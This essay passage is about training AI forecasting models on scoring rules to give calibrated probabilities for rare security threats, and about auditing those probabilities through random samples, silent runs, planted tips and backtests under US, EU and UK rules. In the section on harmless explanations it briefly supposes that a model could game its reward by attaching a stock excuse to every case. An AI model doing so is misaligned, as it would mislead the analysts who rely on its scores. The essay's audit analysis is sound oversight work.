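To learn calibrated probabilities, a model needs many questions with known answers, which are easy to create from past news. A developer picks a past date, gives the model only articles from before it, asks about something that happened later, scores the forecast and trains the model on the score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-as-Label* that this training improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. The model also outperformed one seven times its size that had not been trained this way.

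Turtel, Tetlock and others later compared five proper scoring rules on 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Reward | Calibration gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 4.3 | 0.165 |
| Brier | 5.7 | 0.165 |
| Spherical | 5.4 | 0.168 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 4.5 | 0.168 |
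| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 9.5 | 0.173 |

All the rules reward honest probabilities, but the models trained with them differed somewhat. The logarithmic reward gave the best calibration and the Brier reward the best discrimination. Turtel and colleagues did most of the training runs only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The evidence that every rule but the last improved the model is stronger than the evidence for choosing one over another.

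About 27% of the training events happened, and the researchers did not test other base rates. Rare events make it harder to get the many examples that a threat model needs. The training set contained about 1,900 events that happened. At a base rate of 1%, the same number of questions would have contained about 70, and a developer would need about 191,000 questions to get 1,900. The Beta(2,8) scoring rule may not suit very rare threats, because it gives the most weight to errors at probabilities of about 12%, and below about 1.5% it gives them less weight than the Brier score does.

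A forecaster also has to find evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for articles itself and to forecast each of 1,028 prediction-market events on several dates as news came in. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are much higher than the others given here because they add up the errors on several possible outcomes. A forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Both the searching and the probabilities improved. A service needs to distinguish between the two because an analyst could correct errors in the reported probabilities with a formula, but would need a better search to find evidence the model missed, such as Keller's fence contract.

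*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) had a small model write its own forecasts on about 50,000 questions drawn from news. Rewarding both accuracy and calibration worked better than using the Brier score alone, which gave the model little to learn from on hard questions. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and otherwise made low-confidence guesses. A security service would want the same behaviour from a system that proposes hypotheses.

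A model may already know the answers to old questions, so the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. This problem is especially likely with terrorism cases, since a model that has read about Zacarias Moussaoui can recall the outcome of his case instead of weighing the evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on live questions and waiting for the outcomes. The model's accuracy generally improved over eight days of training, but waiting is harder with plots, which can take years to come to light.

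### Do repeated answers help?

A developer can also estimate a model's confidence without outcome data, by asking it the same question many times and treating the share of matching answers as its confidence. This can expose uncertainty that a single answer hides, but the answers may all share one mistake. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's repeated answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, while its internal activity shows signs of uncertainty. Similarly, twenty answers about Keller based on the same five records are not independent evidence, just as the neighbour's three complaints are not.

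Agreement between a model's repeated answers is also a poor measure of small probabilities. A model that correctly estimates the probability of a threat at 1% will probably answer "harmless" every time, which looks like certainty. Asking it for a probability each time and averaging the results makes more sense. Damani and colleagues tried this and found only a modest improvement, because the model's repeated estimates were already close together.

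### What does the training label record?

All these methods fit the model to the outcomes labeled true in its training records. It is easy to record whether staff opened a file but hard to record whether the plot was real. The FBI's tip model, which predicts "lead value", is trained mostly on the first kind of label. Suppose another service trains a model to predict whether staff will open a file, and two groups of its tips turn out as in the invented numbers below.

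| | Tips the model puts at 60% | Tips the model puts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | 500 | 1,000 |
| Staff opened a file | 300 | 20 |
| Opened files that proved real | 15 | 1 |
| Real threats that staff never opened | 0 | 14 |
| True share of real threats | 3% | 1.5% |

The model is perfectly calibrated to staff decisions. It rates the first group 30 times as high as the second, although real threats are only twice as common in the first. Perhaps the second group consists of rambling letters that reviewers have always closed.

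A manager might notice that 5% of opened files turn out to involve real threats and multiply every score by 5%. That gives 3% for the first group, which is correct, and 0.1% for the second, which is 15 times too low. The records would not reveal the mistake, because they include outcomes only for cases that someone investigated. More data of the same kind would make the model reproduce investigators' past suspicions more closely.

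News questions don't have this problem, because an election or a ceasefire becomes public whether or not the forecaster expected it. Services could get closer to that by separately recording that a file was opened, what was found and why it was closed. They could also train models on smaller claims that an investigation soon settles, such as whether a suspect visited a power station outside his working hours. These are more common than plots and have clearer answers. But a model that is well calibrated about journeys may still be badly calibrated about intentions. The gap in Damani and colleagues' experiment similarly grew from 3 to 21 points on unfamiliar questions.

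### Should the model abstain or offer a harmless explanation?

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t ÷ (1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. For threat hypotheses, t can be the threshold given earlier, F ÷ (F + M). A service that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would set t at 1% and deduct 1/99 of a point for each wrong hypothesis.

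However, abstention discards information. A model that gives no estimate below 1% treats a case at 0.9% the same as one at 0.001%, though a service might want to look again at the first if a new record arrives. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or speculate with a confidence near zero. The low number seems better for a security service, with a separate rule for who sees it.

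A second possibility is to make the model propose at least one harmless explanation beside each threat and divide 100% among these explanations and "something else". In Keller's case the correct division was 2.3% for an attack, 3.1% for copper theft and 94.6% for ordinary work. Training would score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the explanation that proved true. The model could no longer raise its score by replacing the threat with a safer claim, because it would have to include both.

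This method is a proposal, and none of the experiments described here trained a model this way. Damani and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, because on unfamiliar questions their trained model still gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, which a fixed total would prevent. Harmless explanations may also be easier to confirm than the absence of a plot, since an investigator can telephone the power company and ask about a contract. But a man with a genuine contract could still be planning an attack, so confirming the explanation gives strong evidence rather than proof. A model could also learn to attach a stock excuse to every case. Security operations centres would be a good place to try the method first, because their staff find out quickly which explanation was right.

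## How can anyone check that the stated probabilities are right?

Someone has to compare the stated probabilities with outcomes. For rare threats that takes thousands of outcomes, and a security service doesn't have most of them. A service learns how a case turned out only if it investigates, and it investigates the cases that already look dangerous. The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the other cases too. Neither the American nor the European rules on AI require this, and both leave out much of what security services do.

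### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a system has given 1% to 1,000 claims, and the service later learns the truth about all of them. If the system is right, about ten should prove real, but chance will move that count up or down. For n claims with a true rate of p, the typical size of the error is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error here is 0.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.6 points either way, so a count of 5 or 15 would not be evidence against the system.

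Suppose a system gives each of its threat claims a 1% probability. If the true rate is 0.5%, the system is overstating the threat by a factor of two. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of faulting an accurate system needs about 2,600 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the true rate is 2%, the system is understating the threat, which is the more dangerous mistake, but about 1,000 claims are enough to detect it.

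| Stated probability | Claims needed if the true rate is half that | Claims needed if it is double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 85 |
| 1% | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 26,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 2.6 million | 1 million |

A count of zero is especially easy to misread, because the true rate may still be above zero. If 1% of claims are real, a sample of 300 will include no real one about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if none of n claims proves real, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. So even if a developer reports that none of 300 low-scored tips proved real, a service that closes 1.4 million such tips a year could still be closing 14,000 real threats.

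These numbers also hold only if the claims are independent. A thousand claims that all rest on one informant are right or wrong together, so they may provide little more evidence than a single claim. An auditor with few outcomes can learn somewhat more by adding up every stated probability. If the probabilities of 5,000 claims add up to 60, about 60 of the claims should prove real, and a count of 110 would mean that something is wrong. But a system can pass this check while overstating some threats and understating others.

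### Why most outcomes never arrive

Selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines whether anybody learns the outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the name to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that medical statisticians had long known a similar problem as verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test mostly for patients who already seem ill, so a study of only the patients who had it misjudges how well a cheaper test works on everybody. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels in lending, policing, child welfare and financial auditing.

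A model trained on records of people who were investigated estimates how likely a person is to be a threat, given that somebody already thought them worth investigating. Its users want to know how likely a particular person is to be a threat, whether or not anyone had already suspected them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains the general problem.

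Suppose staff investigate 400 of a day's 4,000 tips and find that eight, or 2%, are real threats. The rate for all tips could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of the other 3,600 are real, to 90%, if all of them are. The upper figure is implausible, but the records alone can't rule it out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports that such data can yield only a range when the decision-maker had information that isn't in the records. If we assume that the uninvestigated tips are no more likely to be real than the investigated ones, the range narrows to between 0.2% and 2%.

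An auditor needs two stronger assumptions to get a single figure. Among tips that look alike in the records, the decision to investigate must be unrelated to whether the threat is real. This assumption fails if an examiner heard panic in a caller's voice and the summary left it out. Every kind of tip must also have some chance of being investigated. This was not true of the social media posts that scored below the FBI's threshold, because nobody reviewed them.

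*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests trusting the experts where they always agree and learning from outcomes elsewhere. That may suit fields where experts get regular feedback. In threat work, it would label every rambling letter harmless because reviewers have always closed such letters. This would hide any letters they were wrong to close, which are the mistakes an auditor most needs to find.

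Investigating a case does not always settle it either. An arrest may stop a suspected plot before anyone can tell whether it was real, which is the warning paradox again. A foreign partner may have the answer but not share it. Adversaries also change their behaviour as they learn what draws attention, so probabilities that matched outcomes last year may not match them now. Auditors therefore have to keep sampling.

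### Investigating a random sample of low-scored cases

Random selection deals with both assumptions. If a service investigates low-scored tips chosen at random, the sample resembles all the low-scored tips, including kinds that staff always dismiss. Tax authorities have long audited some randomly chosen returns for the same reason. Random selection also weakens the feedback loops found in police data, because investigators go to places the system would never have sent them.

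Checking a sample of cases reveals only the threats that the checks can detect. If a two-hour check recognises half of the real threats, the measured threat rate will be about half the true one, and the system will look better at clearing people than it is.

Most of the people in the sample will be harmless, and the service will have intruded on their privacy because they were picked at random. In some countries, an officer may lack the legal grounds for more than a search of records the service already holds. Starting with those records and going further only if something turns up would limit the intrusion, but it would also weaken the check.

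### Running the system silently

In a silent run, the system scores every live tip and the service stores the scores, while analysts work as before without seeing them. Each forecast precedes its outcome, so information about the outcome cannot leak into it. The scores also cannot influence the analysts' decisions, so agreement between the two is informative, and an auditor can study the tips on which they differ.

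A silent run can't show whether a tip was real if analysts closed it and the system also scored it low, since nobody investigated it. It also can't show how analysts' decisions change once they see the scores. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the AI agent's wrong verdicts missed far more attacks than analysts who worked without it. A silent run of the same agent would have recorded its errors but not their effect on the analysts.

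If the silent system gives 40% to a tip that an analyst has just closed, ignoring the tip to protect the experiment would be indefensible. A second officer could review any tip above a set score once the analyst has recorded her own judgment, and the log could mark the intervention so that auditors can analyse those tips separately. After the system goes live, a service could keep a small random share of tips on which analysts never see a score, which preserves the comparison for as long as the system runs.

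### Planting known cases

Airports in many countries test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener stops it. A security service could similarly mix invented tips with real ones and record whether they are caught. This would give quick feedback and measure the combined performance of the AI system and the people who use it.

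If 90 of 100 planted tips get through to an investigator, sensitivity to tips of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This test can't measure precision or calibration, because the service decided how many threats to plant. It also covers only threats that somebody thought to invent. Before October 2023, an Israeli officer asked to plant an extreme scenario would probably have described several dozen attackers, not the thousands who attacked.

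A model may also learn to recognise planted tips by their style, particularly if another model wrote them all. The service must delete the invented people from its databases afterwards, or a later search may return one of them as a real person with a history of complaints. It must also reveal the test before an officer visits anyone because of a planted tip.

Planted cases work best as a check on the other methods. If investigators recognise only 60% of the tips planted in a random sample, an auditor knows roughly how far to raise the rate of real threats found in that sample.

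### Testing on past cases

The quickest test uses past cases whose outcomes are known. The auditor gives the system the file as it stood on some past date, asks for a probability and compares it with what happened. But information from after that date can reach the model in several ways, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from published tests.

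The choice of test questions can give away the answers. For example, a test given in 2025 might include a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can deduce from the date of the test that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026 and the examiner already has the result. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed a forecaster to deduce the answer in a similar way. Questions written from news reports after the events had other shortcuts, and even weak classifiers scored above 80% on one such set. A security service would create the same problem if it tested a model on a mix of plots that reached court and complaints that staff closed in a day, because the model could tell them apart by the length of the file.

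Search tools also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020, they got pages about US electoral procedure, which people connected with that date only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Old records can change too. Enron, the failed energy company, restated several years of its earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. Case files are at least as vulnerable, because officers retitle, merge and annotate them once they know how a case ended.

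The model may also have learned the outcome in training. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, at first said it didn't know of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When told its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, though Paleka and colleagues accept that it may have guessed. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore events after a given date doesn't work reliably, because models cannot tell when they learned what they know.

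Even a faint memory of an event is enough to spoil a test of a model's probabilities. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give 10% to a plot that proved real, for a Brier loss of 0.81. If a half-remembered news story moves it halfway to certainty, its estimate rises to 55% and the loss falls to 0.20. That is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and conclude that leaks improve scores most on events that surprised people and that the training text covered well. The attacks of September 2001 are an example.

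The usual check for leaked answers is to compare a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable by testing five leading models only on questions settled after their training cutoffs, when no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, because a model knows more about the months near its cutoff. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data contain none of the answers. With these methods, they found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged, so tests on past cases can still be worth running.

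Testing a model on secret files can still make its sensitivity look better than it is. The model can't remember a tip that nobody published, but the tips that proved real led to trials and headlines, so it would remember mainly those. The safest past cases to use are those settled after the model's release, with copies of the files that the service froze at the time. Even a test free of leaked outcomes can be scored only on the cases that somebody investigated.

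### An audit for 4,000 tips a day

A service that receives 4,000 tips a day, about as many as the FBI's centre does, could combine these methods. In this invented example, the system sorts tips into three bands. Staff investigate every tip in the top band, as they would anyway, and auditors draw 50 tips a day at random from each of the other two.

| Band | Tips a day | Average stated probability | Investigated a day | Days of tips needed if the true rate is double | Days needed if it is half |
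|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 2% | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| Middle | 900 | 0.2% | 50 | 100 | 260 |
| Bottom | 3,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 2,000 | 5,200 |

At two hours per sampled tip, the audit takes 25 people a day. Reading all 4,000 tips for ten minutes each takes about 83 people, so the audit adds roughly 30% to the centre's work. A service could reduce the daily work by sampling fewer tips and waiting longer for results.

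Auditors also have to wait to learn whether an investigated tip was a real threat. If they wait six months before calling a tip harmless, they can judge the top band after about half a year. For the middle band, they would probably notice within ten months if the true rate was double the stated one, and within fifteen months if it was half. For the bottom band, 2,000 days is five and a half years, and the service will have replaced the model several times by then.

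Audits can still put an upper limit on the rate of real threats in the bottom band. In a year the auditors would investigate 18,250 of its tips and expect to find about two real threats. If they find two, the true rate is probably between 0.001% and 0.04%. Across the band's 1.1 million tips a year, the upper limit would mean about 430 real threats, compared with the 110 implied by the stated probability.

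The same sample also gives an estimate of sensitivity. The auditors examined one tip in 18 from the middle band, so each real threat in that sample represents 18 in the band. Each one in the bottom sample represents 60. If a year's work finds 730 real threats in the top band, 36 in the middle sample and two in the bottom sample, the estimated total is 730 + 648 + 120, or about 1,500. The top band then contains only about half of the real threats, a share that could not be estimated from the investigated cases alone.

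Unresolved cases could make this check unreliable. If 1% of the middle sample, about 180 tips, end without an answer, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. When threats are rare, the share of unresolved cases has to be well below the probability being tested. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar gap in medicine, where treatment decisions leave it unknown whether some patients would have recovered. It keeps the patients with known outcomes separate and uses doctors' guesses for the rest. A service could ask a panel of officers who don't know the system's score to estimate a probability for each unresolved case, then report the result with and without their estimates.

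For every tip, the log would need:

- the text as the system received it, and the original source of each claim
- the score, the model version and the time, stored before anybody acts
- the tip's chance of selection for the sample
- whether the analyst saw the score, and what she judged before seeing it
- what investigators did and found, and whether the case is confirmed, refuted or unresolved.

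These records stay useful when the service changes its model. The outcomes are tied to the tips rather than to the model, so auditors can run a new model on last year's sample and compare its scores with the recorded outcomes, weighting each tip to account for its chance of selection. This works only if the service never trains a model on the sample and the new model has no information about the cases from other sources.

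Each year the service could publish the number of tips in each probability band, their average stated probability, and the shares that proved real, proved harmless or remained unresolved, each share with its margin of error. It could also publish the estimated sensitivity and the share of planted tips that investigators caught. It would not have to publish the thresholds, the planted texts or any case.

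### The American rules and the FBI

US agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, keep humans in charge, offer appeals and collect feedback. They had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps or stop using the system.

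The memorandum usefully calls for tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, but none of its seven practices requires an agency to compare stated probabilities with results or publish an error rate. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment works inside the agency, though not on the system under review.

The exemptions matter more for threat hypotheses. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and OMB only encourages the intelligence agencies to follow the high-impact rules. US law counts the FBI's intelligence elements among those agencies, so part of the FBI's counterterrorism work may fall outside the rules. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency can also exempt an output by deciding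 that it isn't a principal basis for any decision, which is easy to argue for a score that only orders a queue.

Hansen, of the trade publication MeriTalk, reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment when the Justice Department published its 2025 inventory, and that the bureau listed monitoring and fail-safes as still in progress. The nine uses involve identity checks, biometric matching, translation and vehicle tracking, and Hansen does not mention tip scoring. The department missed the April deadline, and FedScoop reported in August that it had still not posted an updated inventory. The FBI told FedScoop that further approvals would appear in the next annual inventory.

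About four months after agencies were supposed to finish the work or switch the systems off, the missing inventory meant that nobody outside could tell whether the safeguards were in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, so the task was feasible for others.

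The FBI has a further difficulty because outside companies appear to have built all but one of its high-impact systems. According to Biometric Update, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2024 that suppliers may embed AI whose workings the bureau can't verify. M-25-21 tells agencies without access to a model to query it and study the answers. Checks that use random samples or planted cases don't require access to the model either.

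The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration and border agencies, shows how the exemptions work in practice. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, when the department updated its inventory in July, the immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status and removed the entries on the tool's safeguards. The agency also retired its "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, which rated from one to five how likely immigrants were to abscond. An outside researcher guessed that the score had not worked. The agency could have found out years earlier by comparing the scores with a sample of outcomes.

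Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. The department's latest directive bans improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of people's future behaviour, but it also lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that ban. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," a lawyer at a civil liberties group told Wilkinson (2026) in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy.

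### The European and British rules

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It does cover a tool that a police force uses for both terrorism and burglary. Since February 2025, the Act has banned predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling. Most other police systems that assess people count as high-risk, and their makers must declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics used.

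Those duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the group includes law enforcement. A system already in use on that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a tip-scoring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

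In Britain, Privacy International argued in November 2026 that broad national security exemptions let the intelligence agencies set aside existing safeguards, including some in data protection law. It also claimed that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main law on surveillance, has significant gaps, partly because AI systems can retain what they learned from personal data and the group considers the existing rules insufficient for that. Privacy International is a campaign group that can't inspect the agencies' systems, which weakens its evidence, but this secrecy also supports its complaint.

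### Secrecy and cleared inspectors

The agencies have serious reasons for secrecy. A list of the planted tips that got through would show an attacker how to word a real message. Outcome records name informants, open investigations and people the service wrongly suspected, and those people have their own interest in privacy. An official might add that the public would see a figure such as "98% of flags were wrong" as a scandal, even where a missed threat would do enough harm to justify every check.

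These arguments for secrecy justify withholding thresholds, texts and case files much better than they justify withholding annual totals, which would be of no use to an attacker. If a figure might mislead readers, that is a reason to publish the base rate and the cost threshold beside it.

Inspectors with security clearance could read records that the public can't. In 2024 the GAO, which audits US agencies for Congress, found that one of the two cybersecurity entries in Homeland Security's AI inventory wasn't AI. Outsiders could not have learned this from the published list. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found inconsistent records of data quality checks on high-impact AI. The EU's AI Act already provides for cleared inspectors when police forces build their own high-risk systems.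 The technical documents stay on police premises, and only regulators with the right clearance may read them.

Giving reviewers clearance doesn't guarantee that anyone else will see their results. For example, the public learned about the low success rate of the NSA's warrantless surveillance tips only after a newspaper sued. A law could require the service to publish the annual totals by default and to justify each omission to a court or a parliamentary committee.

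There may also be too few people to do the work. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that several factors limit both the supply of independent AI testing and the demand for it. An inspector of threat models needs security clearance, statistical training and enough knowledge of investigations to challenge a verdict of "harmless". Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner already has inspectors who can read secret files, but their main task is to check whether agencies used their powers lawfully. They would need statisticians to check whether hypotheses given a 2% probability turned out to be true about 2% of the time.

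The inspector, not the service, should draw the random sample and receive each day's scores before any outcome is known. Otherwise staff could leave out awkward tips or revise a score after an arrest, and the published totals would look just as sound.
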